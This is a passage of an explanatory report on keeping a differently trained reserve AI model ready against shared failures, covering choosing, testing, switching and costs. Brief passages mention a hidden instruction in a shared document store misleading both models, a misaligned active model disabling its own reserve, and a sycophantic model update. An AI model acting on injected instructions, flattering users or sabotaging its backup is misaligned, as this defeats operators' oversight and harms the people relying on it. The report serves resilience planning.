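For a reserve, the early disadvantage matters more than the later benefit. The benefit came from models learning from one another's output, which a reserve model on standby does not do, so it has to be good enough after its original training. The early disadvantage disappeared when the researchers mixed two families of models instead of splitting the data, or when they gave the second model text that the first had not used.

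A developer short of new text could instead train every model on all the text it has. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that when text is scarce but computing power is not, combining separately trained models could give better predictions than even the best single model. A combination can only do better if its members' errors partly differ, so separate runs on the same text evidently produce some useful variety. However, every model would still be trained on anything false or poisoned in that text.

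A compromise would be to exclude only the most worrying sources from the reserve's training data, such as text written by other AI models and sites where anyone can upload code. If those sources make up 5% of the text, the reserve still trains on the other 95%, whereas an even split would leave it with half. The two models would still share any flaw that came from that 95%.

### Architecture and organisation

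Nearly all leading language models use the transformer architecture. Building a reserve on a different architecture means redoing much of the engineering, and the benefit is doubtful. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) compared transformers with two alternatives, Mamba and RWKV, at sizes from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. All three went through similar phases during pre-training. Three simple factors explained up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities the models gave to words: how common a word is, how often it follows the words just before it, and how closely its meaning fits the context.

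That describes ordinary word prediction, and the remaining few per cent could include the rare failures that matter to a reserve. Whether an attack on one model also works on another may depend more on architecture. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites earlier research in which inputs designed to fool one model were more likely to fool another the more similar the models' structures were.

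Asking another organisation to build the reserve changes the most factors at once, including the staff, software, safety data and reward system. It also protects against a legal order to withdraw one company's models, unless the order covers both companies. But it doesn't remove the causes of failure that all developers share, such as overlapping web text. Tieman and Markou compared models from 20 providers and concluded that the models offered little diversity to choose from.

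Ghanem therefore proposes comparing two systems in six respects, not just by vendor. The first three are the training data, the lineage (base weights, any common teacher and the architecture family) and the training procedure, including the vendor's safety data and evaluation tests. The fourth is the toolchain, meaning the prompts, search sources and other software around the model. The last two, which apply when one system checks another, are the method of checking and the standard it checks against. Systems from different vendors differ in training procedure and part of their lineage, but they usually share much of their training data.

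Operators can easily overlook a shared toolchain. If an operator gives the reserve the active model's prompts and connects it to the same document store, a malicious instruction hidden in a document can mislead both models. Ghanem also suggests ways to check for sharing, such as planting harmless markers in public sources to see which models have learned from them. The article reports no new experiment, and its claim that vendors' names predict independence poorly is a hypothesis.

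### A procedure for choosing

There is no established standard for choosing a reserve. The procedure below combines the evidence so far, and nobody is known to have tested it as a whole.

1. Set a competence floor. The operator decides how many mistakes it could tolerate if the reserve did all the work while someone repaired the active model, and rejects any candidate that makes more.
2. Test each remaining candidate's safety on its own. A model that rarely fails when the active model does may still misbehave in other ways. People should mark some of the results, because Goel and colleagues found that AI judges favour models similar to themselves.
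3. Collect cases on which the active model fails, including hard examples of ordinary work, unfamiliar cases and attacks. Run every candidate on them and calculate a separate conditional failure rate for each kind, since a candidate may be independent on one kind and not on another.
4. Compare whole sets of candidates and choose the set that leaves the fewest of these cases without a working model, giving more weight to failures that would do more harm. Then check the result on new cases, because the winner of any such comparison has probably had some luck.
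5. Record each candidate's ancestry: its base weights, its sources of data, and any model whose outputs it learned from. Reject candidates that share base weights with the active model, learned from its outputs, or had the same teacher.

An operator with dozens of candidates could shortlist them before the third step, using Tieman and Markou's comparison of how models write. They found that choosing models whose answers differed in meaning removed fewer wrong majority votes, so a candidate isn't necessarily a good choice just because it expresses different opinions.

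Developers may not disclose or fully know a model's ancestry. Chang and colleagues' results suggest a partial check. Using the prompts that beat a model, they identified its pre-training run among 75 possible runs every time, and a random 50 prompts were enough 98% of the time. But they tested this only on models with the same kind of post-training, and the method has not been shown to detect distillation.

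### Three invented candidates

Suppose a hospital group's active model makes mistakes on 1% of ordinary cases, and the group would accept up to 3% from a reserve. Three candidates, Alder, Birch and Cedar, meet that limit and pass the safety tests. Testers then give them 300 cases that the active model got wrong, 100 from each of three kinds.

| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in ordinary work | 0.8% | 1.5% | 2.8% |
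| Failures on 100 hard cases | 30 | 40 | 75 |
| Failures on 100 unfamiliar cases | 50 | 45 | 70 |
| Failures on 100 attacks | 70 | 35 | 20 |
| Failures on all 300 cases | 150 (50%) | 120 (40%) | 165 (55%) |

Alder is more accurate than all the other models, including the active one, but Birch is the best single reserve if the three kinds of case matter equally. With 300 cases, the 95% confidence interval for Birch's conditional failure rate is about 34% to 46%. A group worried mainly about attacks would do better with Cedar, even though it makes the most mistakes in ordinary work.

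If the group can afford two reserves, the testers also need to know how often each pair of candidates fails on the same cases. Suppose Alder and Birch both fail on 93 of the 300 cases, Alder and Cedar on 80, and Birch and Cedar on 60. Birch and Cedar are the best pair, although Cedar is the worst of the three by itself. Adding Alder as a third reserve would only reduce the number of cases without a working model from 60 to 49.

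Alder's record then shows that its developer trained it partly on the active model's outputs, which may explain why it fails on so many of the same attacks. This training would be a reason to reject Alder even if its results had been better, because it might have passed on a flaw that none of the 300 cases triggers.

The group can't rely on these figures for long. Ghanem argues that independence is a property of a pair of systems, so testers must measure it again whenever either system gets a new model or vendor, or is fine-tuned again. Ghanem also advises keeping the test cases secret and replacing them regularly, since anyone who knows them can prepare for them.

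Suppose the active model's developer releases an update that fixes 150 of the 300 failures, but only 10 of the 60 on which Birch and Cedar both fail. The active model still fails on 150 cases, and both reserves fail on 50 of those. The share of its known failures that the reserves cannot cover has risen from 20% to 33%, even though neither reserve has changed.

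## How is a different backup kept ready and brought into service?

Even a well-chosen reserve model is useless if its operators can't run it when the active model fails. They have to store it, keep testing it, notice the failure and switch. Nobody is known to have done all of this with a differently trained AI model, but people have done parts of it with seeds, generators and spacecraft, and their experience shows how backups tend to fail.

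### Storing a different stock

Hybrid maize seed comes from crossing two varieties. Until the 1960s, seed companies paid workers to pull the tassels, or male flowers, off one variety so that it couldn't pollinate itself. The companies then began to breed in a trait called Texas male-sterile cytoplasm, which did away with this work by stopping plants from producing working pollen. By 1970 an estimated 85 to 90% of US maize had the trait, according to Bauer's *The Corn Blight Problem*. Breeders didn't know that the trait also made plants very vulnerable to a new strain of southern corn leaf blight, until then a minor fungal disease. The blight spread from Florida to Minnesota and Ontario in one season. Together with drought in some areas, it cut the national harvest by about 15%, and some fields lost almost everything.

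Growers went back to seed without the trait. This seed cost more to produce, because workers had to remove the tassels by hand again, and the plants performed less well, as North Dakota State University's *Maternal Inheritance and Maternal Effects* notes. In 1971 growers planted 5 to 20% more of it than expected in most regions, especially in the states that had suffered most, but many still planted vulnerable seed.

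The 1971 harvest set a record. According to the university's teaching notes, the resistant seed saved the crop. Bauer, who used field observations made every two weeks across the Corn Belt, gives most of the credit to the weather. A warm, dry spring let farmers plant early, and a cool, dry spell in midsummer slowed the fungus. Even so, about 55% of the acreage had slight or mild infection. Bauer's evidence is better, and it suggests the backup was still too small in its first year and farmers were lucky with the weather.

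By late summer 1970, researchers had found the cause of the corn blight epidemic and a likely solution. According to the plant pathologist Pataky, the solution was in place two years later, after a cycle of seed production, and average yield was 10% higher than ever before. Producing enough of the substitute took longer than the months spent finding it. The 2024 article *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* argues that the epidemic was an unlucky result of a useful technology rather than a grievous error by breeders. If so, more careful breeders might have made the same choice, and keeping a different stock would have been better protection.

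Ecologists call a general version of this argument the insurance hypothesis. In *Biodiversity and ecosystem productivity in a fluctuating environment* (1999), Yachi and Loreau modelled species whose growth varies with conditions. Suppose, for example, that one grass yields 10 tonnes in a wet year and 2 in a dry year, while another yields 3 and 7. If wet and dry years are equally common, a field of the first grass averages 6 tonnes and a field of the second averages 5. A field divided equally between them yields 6.5 and 4.5 tonnes. Its average of 5.5 is slightly lower than the first grass's, but its yield varies much less. If the better-suited grass takes over the whole field each year, the yields are 10 and 7, and the average rises to 8.5.

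Yachi and Loreau found that yield in their model was both steadier and higher on average. Both benefits depend on response diversity, so they disappear if all the species react identically. In a meadow, the better-suited species can take over through competition, but an AI operator has to arrange the switch to a better-suited model.

The Svalbard Global Seed Vault in Arctic Norway has shown that a stored backup can work after years of disuse. It holds duplicate seeds for gene banks around the world. One of these, ICARDA, which specialises in crops for dry regions, deposited 116,476 samples from its collection in Syria between 2008 and 2014 and withdrew them all in three shipments in 2015, 2017 and 2019. Crop Trust's *An International Rescue Mission from Syria to Svalbard* quotes the vault's coordinator as saying that no sample was lost and all germinated well.

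The Syrian gene bank was still operating when the withdrawals began, but conditions in the country prevented it from growing enough seed to meet demand, according to the Norwegian government's *Svalbard Global Seed Vault returns seeds to Syrian Gene Bank*. A backup can therefore be needed while the original still exists, as happened when a legal order made Claude Fable 5 unavailable.

Recovery was slow because ICARDA had to grow more seed from each sample. It received 38,073 samples in Lebanon and Morocco in autumn 2015, sowed them by November and harvested new seed from some of them in 2016, according to the Svalbard Global Seed Vault's *ICARDA seeds safe back in Lebanon and Morocco* (2017). It also replaced what it had taken, and by the last withdrawal it had sent 42,729 new samples to Svalbard, according to the Seed Vault's *Withdrawal of ICARDA Aleppo seeds accomplished*. AI operators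 would also have to replace a reserve model that enters service, because it becomes the active model and leaves the reserve empty.

A useful reserve has to be both different from the original and available in quantity. The vault's duplicates protect against losing seeds, but they have the same weaknesses as the originals. The maize growers' alternative seed was different but scarce.

### Storing a model and finding machines to run it

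At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about two terabytes, so they fit on one large disk and a technician can copy them in hours. To use them, the operator also needs the tokenizer (which divides text into the units the model reads), the software that runs the model, and instructions for formatting its prompts and connecting it to tools. The operator should keep copies of everything, including the weights, in more than one place, at least one of them out of reach of the active model and anyone who gains control of it.

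Serving capacity, meaning enough specialised chips to handle the work, is harder to arrange. If an operator withdraws its active model, the reserve can use that model's chips as long as its software is compatible and the data centre is sound. But if the reserve belongs to another company, the operator depends on that company having spare chips.

Suppose 50 firms name the same second provider as their backup, and each would need 2% of that provider's total capacity. If the provider keeps 10% spare, it can take on five of the firms. Each firm could switch successfully in a drill, but if a flaw in the active model made them all switch at once, 45 would have no service. The maize growers faced a similar shortage when they all wanted the same seed. Operators can pay for guaranteed capacity or decide in advance which work to drop. For example, a hospital might keep medication checks running and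 stop drafting appointment letters.

Operators also have to choose how ready to keep the reserve.

| Kind of standby | What is running | Speed of takeover | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | Nothing, because the model is only in storage | Slow | Broken software and missing chips may stay hidden until the emergency |
| Warm | A few copies, on test cases and stored work | Fast for a little of the work, slower for all of it | The chips cost money but serve no customers |
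| Partly active | Copies that handle a small share of real work | Fastest | Attackers and bad data can reach the model |

A partly active model is already in service, so it is not strictly a reserve. Its connections are in daily use, so staff discover quickly when one breaks. However, attackers can practise on it, and its developers will be under pressure to correct it in the same ways as the active model. An operator with two reserve models could keep one warm for essential work and the other cold, in case the warm one also fails.

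### Testing a backup that rarely runs

Nuclear plants have the best statistics on backups that stand idle. Each US plant has emergency generators, usually diesel, to power its safety equipment if the electricity grid fails. *Enhanced Component Performance Study* (Ma, 2023) counted 282 failures to start in 105,430 attempts between 1998 and 2022, or about 1 in 370. In recent years, plants have started each of the 234 generators in their main emergency power systems about 17 times a year.

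Over 95% of these starts were tests, which may not predict what happens in an emergency. Ma compared them with 597 unplanned starts since 2003 in which a plant had actually lost power to its safety equipment. The failure rate in tests implied 1.3 failures, and there were none. This is reassuring, but by the rule for rare events described earlier, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.5%, nearly twice the rate in the full record. Even after twenty years, emergencies alone would have given the plants little evidence of how reliable their generators were.

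Frequent testing and repair also take a backup out of service. The generators were unavailable for testing or maintenance about 1.5% of the time, more than five times their chance of failing to start. An AI reserve can become unavailable in the same way if engineers take it offline for each software change. An operator with two reserve models can avoid this gap by working on them one at a time.

A successful start also doesn't show that a backup will keep running. In *System Study*, Ma (2025) estimated that, for the 93 reactors then operating, a plant's whole emergency power system fails to start about 6 times in 10,000 but fails to start or run for 24 hours about 18 times in 10,000. A drill that sends a reserve model a few requests and then turns it off would likewise miss faults that appear only under a full day's load, such as a memory leak or a log that fills the disk. Ma's estimates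 also leave out human error, which a drill with the real staff would include.

Most tests check one generator at a time, so they don't reveal every cause that could disable several at once. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Lessons Learnt from Common-Cause Failure of Emergency Diesel Generators* draws on 224 common-cause events recorded internationally between 1977 and 2012. The limitation of testing is worse for software, because identical copies pass the same tests and contain the same undiscovered faults.

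For digital safety systems, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore also requires an analysis of possible common-cause failures. *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (Veil, 2023) sets out the current rules. A company that wants to install such a system must consider each plausible common-cause failure and show that it can prevent the failure or limit its effects, or that the risk is too small to matter. If a failure poses a significant risk and the company can't show that other measures are adequate, it must provide a "diverse means" of protection and document why this backup is unlikely to fail from the same cause. *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (NRC, 2024) gives NRC reviewers detailed guidance on hidden design defects.

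The backup may do the same job as the main system or a different job that also protects the plant. It doesn't have to meet the full standard for safety systems, as long as it is good enough to work reliably when needed. For AI, the same rule would allow a backup that is a weaker model or a process that uses no model. If a hospital's AI-written summaries become unreliable, its doctors could go back to reading the original notes for the most serious cases, though not for every patient.

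### How tests can mislead

The Space Shuttle's engineers found that testing a backup alongside the main system can hide errors that both share. Four of the Shuttle's five main computers ran identical flight software. A fault in that software could have disabled all four, so the fifth ran a separately written program, the Backup Flight System, during launch and landing. To save money, engineers reused the main system's test data for the backup. Chevers's *Shuttle Avionics Software Development Trials, Tribulations, and Successes* describes one test in which the two programs' results agreed closely and both were wrong. The error would not have had a major effect on the flight, but from then on the backup team did more of its own analysis.

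The engineers also realised that most test cases described ordinary flight, although the backup would take over only after a massive failure of the main system. They added about 100 "stress cases" with abnormal conditions and combined them into 37 test runs. A few runs failed, each because of a mistake in procedure or a misunderstanding of what the test was for.

An AI reserve also needs to be tested under stress, because it might have to take over with a backlog of requests, missing records or an attack still under way. A hospital's reserve model might handle 1,000 stored summaries perfectly, but if it has never started with 20,000 requests waiting, the hospital doesn't know whether it will process the urgent ones first or run out of memory. The staff need practice as well, since the person on duty may never have seen the switch used.

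Much of this testing checks whether the reserve is compatible with the surrounding software. Suppose the active model writes "2x/day" in a list of medicines, which a pharmacy program can read. The reserve writes "twice daily", so the program discards the line and the patient misses a medicine, even though the reserve interpreted the record correctly. Operators can find such problems only by running the whole chain of software. They can then give the reserve its own prompts or add a small program that converts its output, and repeat the test whenever a prompt, tool or format changes.

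Safety tests also go out of date. A reserve model that was hard to attack two years ago may be vulnerable to a technique invented since. It may also have gained access to new tools, and a model that was safe when it could only write summaries may not be safe when it can order medicines. Testers should therefore repeat the safety tests on a schedule, so that an emergency requires only a short final check. If they find a weakness that the active model shares, a filter around the reserve might be a better repair than training both models on the same corrections.

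### Detecting a shared failure

Nuclear operators must be able to see what is happening in a plant even if its digital control system displays false information. The NRC's policy therefore requires displays and manual controls in the main control room that are independent of the digital system and unlikely to fail from the same cause, unless a plant can justify another approach. A company that uses its active model to check that model's own work lacks this independent check, because the monitor can share the model's flaw and miss the resulting errors.

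A second system can give that warning, but people may misread it, as they did on 10 April 1981, the day planned for the first Shuttle launch. About 20 minutes before the scheduled time, the backup computer could not synchronise with the four main ones. The fault was in the main system, but engineers first assumed the backup was faulty because the main system had been running perfectly for almost 30 hours, as Garman (1981) explains in *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World*.

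The main computers collected data in a repeating cycle, and the backup, which received the same data, had to know when to expect it. When staff turned on the first main computer, it miscalculated its starting time, and almost all its processes began one cycle late. A few kept the correct time, including the one that collected commands from Mission Control, so they seemed to be a cycle early compared with the rest. The backup protected itself from errors in the main system by ignoring any data line with unexpected traffic, so it ignored two of the four groups of critical lines.

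The cause was a change that programmers had made about two years earlier and adjusted a year later. After the adjustment, there was a 1 in 67 chance that the error would occur when the first computer started up. It had apparently appeared once in a laboratory about four months before the launch, but nobody followed it up. Restarting the computers cleared the problem, and the Shuttle flew two days later. Chevers notes that the mission could have succeeded even with the error, because the backup would have corrected itself after taking over.

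A disagreement between the active model and a reserve doesn't show which one is wrong. Staff will tend to suspect the unfamiliar reserve, particularly if the active model has worked well for months. Someone has to check both answers against an independent source, such as the original document, a bank's ledger or a pharmacy's records.

Suppose a hospital group's active model produces 10,000 summaries a day, and an update introduces a flaw that spoils 2% of them. Each night, the reserve redoes a random 1% of the summaries from stored records, or 100 cases, of which about 2 have the flaw. If the reserve has a conditional failure rate of 40% on flawed cases and makes the same mistake as the active model whenever it fails, it will disagree with the active model on an average of 1.2 flawed summaries a day.

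After three days, there is a 97% chance that at least one flawed summary has produced a disagreement, but by then the active model has written about 600 flawed summaries. The models will also disagree on some good summaries. If they do so in 5% of cases, staff will have about five false alarms to examine each day alongside roughly one real one, and they may not recognise the pattern at once. A larger sample would reveal the flaw sooner but require more checking.

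Cases from other organisations can help detect a common-mode failure, because it affects many organisations at once. If 200 hospitals each see one strange summary a week, each may decide it isn't worth investigating. A shared register would receive 200 reports each week, and someone could notice that they describe the same mistake.

Fixed rules are another independent check. A program that uses no language model can confirm that every medicine in a summary appears in the patient's record. It will miss subtler errors, but a flaw in the active model cannot make it approve an invented medicine.

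### Switching

The Shuttle's crew had to switch to the backup, a fifth computer, by hand. The control let either the four main computers or the backup fly the Shuttle, but never both. An AI system that can take actions needs the same rule. If an active agent and its replacement both handle an unpaid invoice, they may pay the supplier twice.

To take over mid-flight, the backup had to know what the Shuttle was doing. Most of this information came from the same sensor data that the main system used, but the backup also needed a little from the main computers. Humphrey and Price, in a paper published alongside Chevers's, describe how the designers made this safer. The backup compared the copies it received from the separate main computers, took a vote and checked that the result was reasonable. It sent no software-generated data back, so an error in the backup could not spread to the main system.

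An AI reserve can follow the same principle by working from original records. If it takes over a patient's case, it should read the doctors' notes and test results, not the active model's earlier summary, which may contain the error that prompted the switch. If it takes over payments, it should check the bank's ledger to see what has been paid. After an incident like the Hugging Face attack, operators should also clear or rebuild the computing environment before the reserve starts.

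The astronauts trained to decide quickly because the backup stayed ready for only a short while after the main system failed and stopped collecting the data the backup needed. They could not switch back afterwards, and when in doubt they would normally stay with the main system. AI operators can usually return to the active model, but the reserve will have written records and started tasks in the meantime. They should save the active model's state before switching and decide what evidence they would need to trust it again.

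Adding a backup also made the Shuttle more complex. Programmers had to make the main software more regular so that the backup could follow it, and the mixture of two designs was one of the causes of the 1981 delay. Garman reports that people on the project still debated whether the whole system was more reliable than the main software would have been if it had matured alone. NASA originally planned to remove the backup after the test flights, but kept it because reports of software faults declined gradually and didn't stop. By the time Chevers wrote, no crew had needed it. The Shuttle is therefore good evidence of what it takes to keep a different backup ready, but not of how well one works in an emergency.

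### Who should decide, and when?

The NRC's policy allows either automatic or manual activation of a diverse backup, provided it happens in time. For AI, automatic switching suits failures that are easy to recognise, such as a model that stops responding. If the suspected failure is a flaw in the model's judgement, a person usually needs to decide whether to switch, because the evidence is ambiguous and an attacker might fake it to force a switch to a weaker model.

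Waiting for proof of a flaw can do more harm than switching on a false alarm. In the hospital example, suppose the active model normally makes mistakes in 0.1% of summaries and the reserve in 0.5%. If the group switches for a day when nothing is wrong, it gets about 40 more faulty summaries. If the flaw is real, the active model produces about 210 faulty summaries a day and the reserve about 129, so switching prevents 81. The group does better on average by switching once it thinks there is at least a one in three chance that the flaw is real (40 ÷ 121). This calculation treats all mistakes as equally harmful. It also ignores the disruption of switching, which would raise the threshold.

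Someone must have the authority to act on this judgement. A developer can withdraw a model everywhere, but it has a commercial reason to delay and may not know how much harm a mistake does in a hospital. The hospital knows the harm but sees only its own cases. A regulator can see cases from many organisations but usually acts slowly. A reasonable arrangement would let each operator, such as a hospital, switch its own services without permission, and let a developer or regulator recommend or order a wider switch. The plan should name a person on duty at any hour and a deputy, because an unanswered call could lose the time that a warm reserve saves.

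Who can access the switch to the reserve matters as much as who has the authority to use it. If the active model runs the operator's software systems, it could disable the reserve by accident or, if it were misaligned, on purpose. The switch and the reserve's stored weights should therefore be kept on accounts and machines that the active model can't reach.

Unless the danger is immediate, operators can move work to the reserve in stages. They might give it 1% of requests, check the results for an hour, then give it 10% and finally all of them. This limits the damage if the reserve has a fault of its own, but it keeps the active model in use for longer.

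### What companies and regulators do now

OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update in April 2025 is the best-known case of a developer replacing a faulty model with a backup. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April. Its automated tests had looked good, and users in a trial had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for excessive agreement with users and released the update anyway.

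By Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company had a working backup, the capacity to run it and the authority to switch, so most of the delay came from detecting the problem. But the backup was an earlier version of the same model, so it helped only because that version didn't have the fault.

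Failover between hosts is faster and often automatic. Customers can use Anthropic's models through Amazon's and Google's clouds as well as from Anthropic itself, and routing services such as OpenRouter can send a request to another host when the first is down. This solves the problems of capacity and compatibility fairly well because the model stays the same, but its flaws stay too. Failover between hosts also may not work if an order is issued against the model itself.

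Some routers also let customers list a different model as their second choice, which comes closer to a diverse reserve. However, the router usually switches in response to an error message or a long delay, so it does not switch when the first model gives a confident wrong answer. Customers are also likely to choose the second model for its price and quality, not its independence.

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons include research, users' attachment to particular models and the models' possible welfare, but not insurance against failure. The stored models would be a cold standby with no promised serving capacity, and only Anthropic could bring them back. They all come from one developer, and nobody has announced choosing any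 of them because its errors correlate weakly with those of the current models. An operator that wants a stored model under its own control can download an open-weight one, but would still have to test it and find machines to run it.

Regulators have begun to require plans for replacing a technology supplier. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and other financial firms to have exit strategies for outside technology services that support critical or important functions. They must identify alternatives, plan how to switch to them and test those plans. The rules cover cases where a supplier fails or its service gets worse, so they can apply to a bank that depends on another company's AI model. Under the EU's AI Act, makers of high-risk systems may also use technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, to make those systems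 robust.

A bank could satisfy either law with a second model that makes the same mistakes as the first, because neither requires the alternative to fail differently. The NRC's policy, however, calls for documented reasons why the backup is unlikely to share the main system's failure. A financial regulator that adopted a similar rule would have to decide what evidence to accept. It could ask for the backup's conditional failure rate on the bank's own cases, a record of both models' training, and the results of a recent drill under full load.

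## When is a reserve worth its cost, and when could diversity add to the danger?

A rule that made banks keep a differently trained backup would cost them money every year, and in most years they would never use it. The same is true of fire insurance, and a similar calculation shows when it is worth buying. On average, a reserve pays for itself if

q × s × L > C

where q is the yearly probability that the active models fail together badly enough for operators to withdraw them, s is the probability that the reserve then works, L is the loss that a working reserve avoids, and C is the yearly cost of training, testing, securing and serving it. For the reserve to work, someone has to notice the failure in time, the switch has to succeed, there have to be enough chips, and the reserve must not have the same flaw.

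### What a reserve costs

Training a leading model takes less computing than many outsiders had assumed. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published in December, contains internal data on how Anthropic trains its models. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million.

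The figure includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. A reader replied there that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more. The final run is also only part of the cost. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how developers use a lot of computing on experiments to find a good training recipe before they commit to a long run. The developer of a reserve would have to repeat some of those experiments, because copying the active model's recipe would bring back some of the shared causes of failure. It might also need a larger final run. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, believes the company trains more efficiently than its rivals, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

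A reserve that is a year behind the best models would be much cheaper. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. They estimated that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year as methods improve. The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from no reduction to a fiftyfold reduction.

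The full saving is larger than sixfold because leading developers also use more computing every year. In the formula that Ho and colleagues fitted, capability rises with the logarithm of training compute:

capability = k × log(compute) + b

Here b measures the quality of the methods, and k, about 0.168, measures how much extra computing helps. The best models gain about 0.55 units of capability a year, so with today's methods, a model a year behind the best needs e^(0.55/0.168), or about 26, times less computing. On the earlier assumptions, its final run would cost about $5 million instead of $140 million. The factor ranges from about 16 to about 100, depending on which family of Llama models the value of k comes from. Ho and colleagues assume that methods improve equally at every scale. If the improvements help large runs most, a small reserve model would save less.

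Such a reserve would also be noticeably weaker. A gap of 0.55 units is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues also related their scale to the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a person. By that conversion, a year's progress multiplies that length by 7.6, so a reserve a year behind could complete tasks about an eighth as long as the active model's.

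A reserve may now fall as far behind the newest models in six months as it used to in a year, because AI progress seems to have roughly doubled in speed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the rate of improvement at the frontier nearly doubled in April 2024, from about 8 to about 15 points a year on its own index. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

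A reserve model can catch up more cheaply through post-training than through a new pre-training run. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pre-training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital. A developer could likewise keep a reserve's pre-trained weights for several years and update only the post-training. But the newest reinforcement learning methods could also give the reserve the active model's newest bad behaviors.

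Saving money can also reduce independence in other ways. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on every combination of a year's public training recipe and a year's public data, from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, while better models made it 3.7 times more efficient. If large models follow the same pattern, a reserve trained on different text will get most of the saving only if its developer can select and clean that text equally well. A developer in a hurry could distil a leading model instead. Epoch AI notes that AI development now relies heavily on distillation and synthetic data. Both can pass a teacher model's weaknesses on to the reserve.

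### A worked example

Suppose a government is considering two reserves for services that all depend on one model. One would match the best current models, and the other would be a year behind. It would replace either one every year. The costs below are invented, except for the cost of the final training run.

| Yearly cost, $ million | Matches the best models | A year behind |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | 140 | 5 |
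| Experiments, data and staff | 140 | 50 |
| Testing and drills | 20 | 20 |
| Security | 20 | 20 |
| Standby chips | 88 | 35 |
| Total | 408 | 130 |

If the active model failed, the country would lose $500 million a day for 30 days, or $15 billion. Each reserve has a 50% chance of working. If it worked, the stronger reserve could do 90% of the active model's work and avoid $13.5 billion of the loss, while the weaker one could do 60% and avoid $9 billion.

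If the yearly probability of failure is 2%, the weaker reserve saves an average of $90 million a year and costs $130 million, so it isn't worth buying. It breaks even at a probability of 2.9%, and the stronger reserve breaks even at 6%. But the stronger reserve costs $278 million more than the weaker one, and it avoids a further $4.5 billion in losses in only half of failures. It is therefore the better choice only if the probability of failure is above about 12%.

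The cost of the final run hardly affects the decision about the weaker reserve. With a saving factor of 16 to 100, the run costs between $1.4 million and $9 million, which changes the total by less than $5 million. But raising the probability of failure from 1% to 10% raises the average yearly saving from $45 million to $450 million. The size of the loss matters just as much as the probability of failure. The chance that the reserve works is the next most important factor, and it matters less because it can't exceed 100%.

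The probability of failure is also the hardest input to estimate. Even if a country depended on AI for five years without a common-mode failure, that record would rule out only yearly probabilities above about 45%. Reasonable people could therefore agree on everything a developer can measure and still disagree about whether to build a reserve. One could also favour a reserve that loses money on average, just as most buyers of fire insurance accept an average loss, because a very large loss is harder to bear than many small payments.

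### Why companies may buy too little

A company deciding whether to pay for a reserve counts its own losses but ignores most of the losses to others. Suppose 100 firms use the same model, and its failure would cost each firm $10 million and that firm's customers another $30 million. If the model has a 2% chance of failing each year and a reserve would prevent these losses half the time, the reserve would save each firm an average of $100,000 a year. If one shared reserve costs $25 million a year, no firm will buy it alone, and each has a reason to wait for the others to pay. Even the firms' combined savings would be only $10 million a year. Including customers, the reserve would save an average of $40 million a year, which is $15 million more than it costs.

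Companies also have little reason to differ from one another. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that firms can all sensibly choose the same algorithm and all end up worse off, even if nothing unexpected happens. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own staff or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest candidate still available on its list.

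In a small invented case that shows how this can go wrong, two of three candidates are equally good and one is unsuitable. A firm's own staff rank the unsuitable candidate first 10% of the time and second 30%. The algorithm never ranks that candidate first, but ranks them second 34% of the time. The table shows how often a firm hires the unsuitable candidate.

| | Other firm uses its own staff | Other firm uses the algorithm |
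|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its own staff | 16.3% | 17.5% |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 7.7% | 17.0% |

Each firm makes fewer bad hires with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. So both firms adopt it, and both make bad hires 17% of the time instead of 16.3%. The loss comes from the firm that chooses second. Its own staff would give it a fresh opinion on the remaining candidates, but the shared algorithm gives it the second name on a list that the first firm has already used.

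The loss from sharing an algorithm is often small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, the two firms' hires were worth about 4% less in total than if both had used their own staff, and in another, with three firms, the difference was about 0.2%. They also found cases where sharing the algorithm makes no difference or helps. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) later proved that when any number of firms choose selfishly, the total value of their hires is at least half of the best possible.

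That guarantee assumes that every ranking is more likely to order two candidates correctly than incorrectly. It weakens as rankings depart from this condition, and it can disappear. A shared flaw could make an algorithm consistently prefer the wrong candidates, so the guarantee offers little assurance against common-mode failure.

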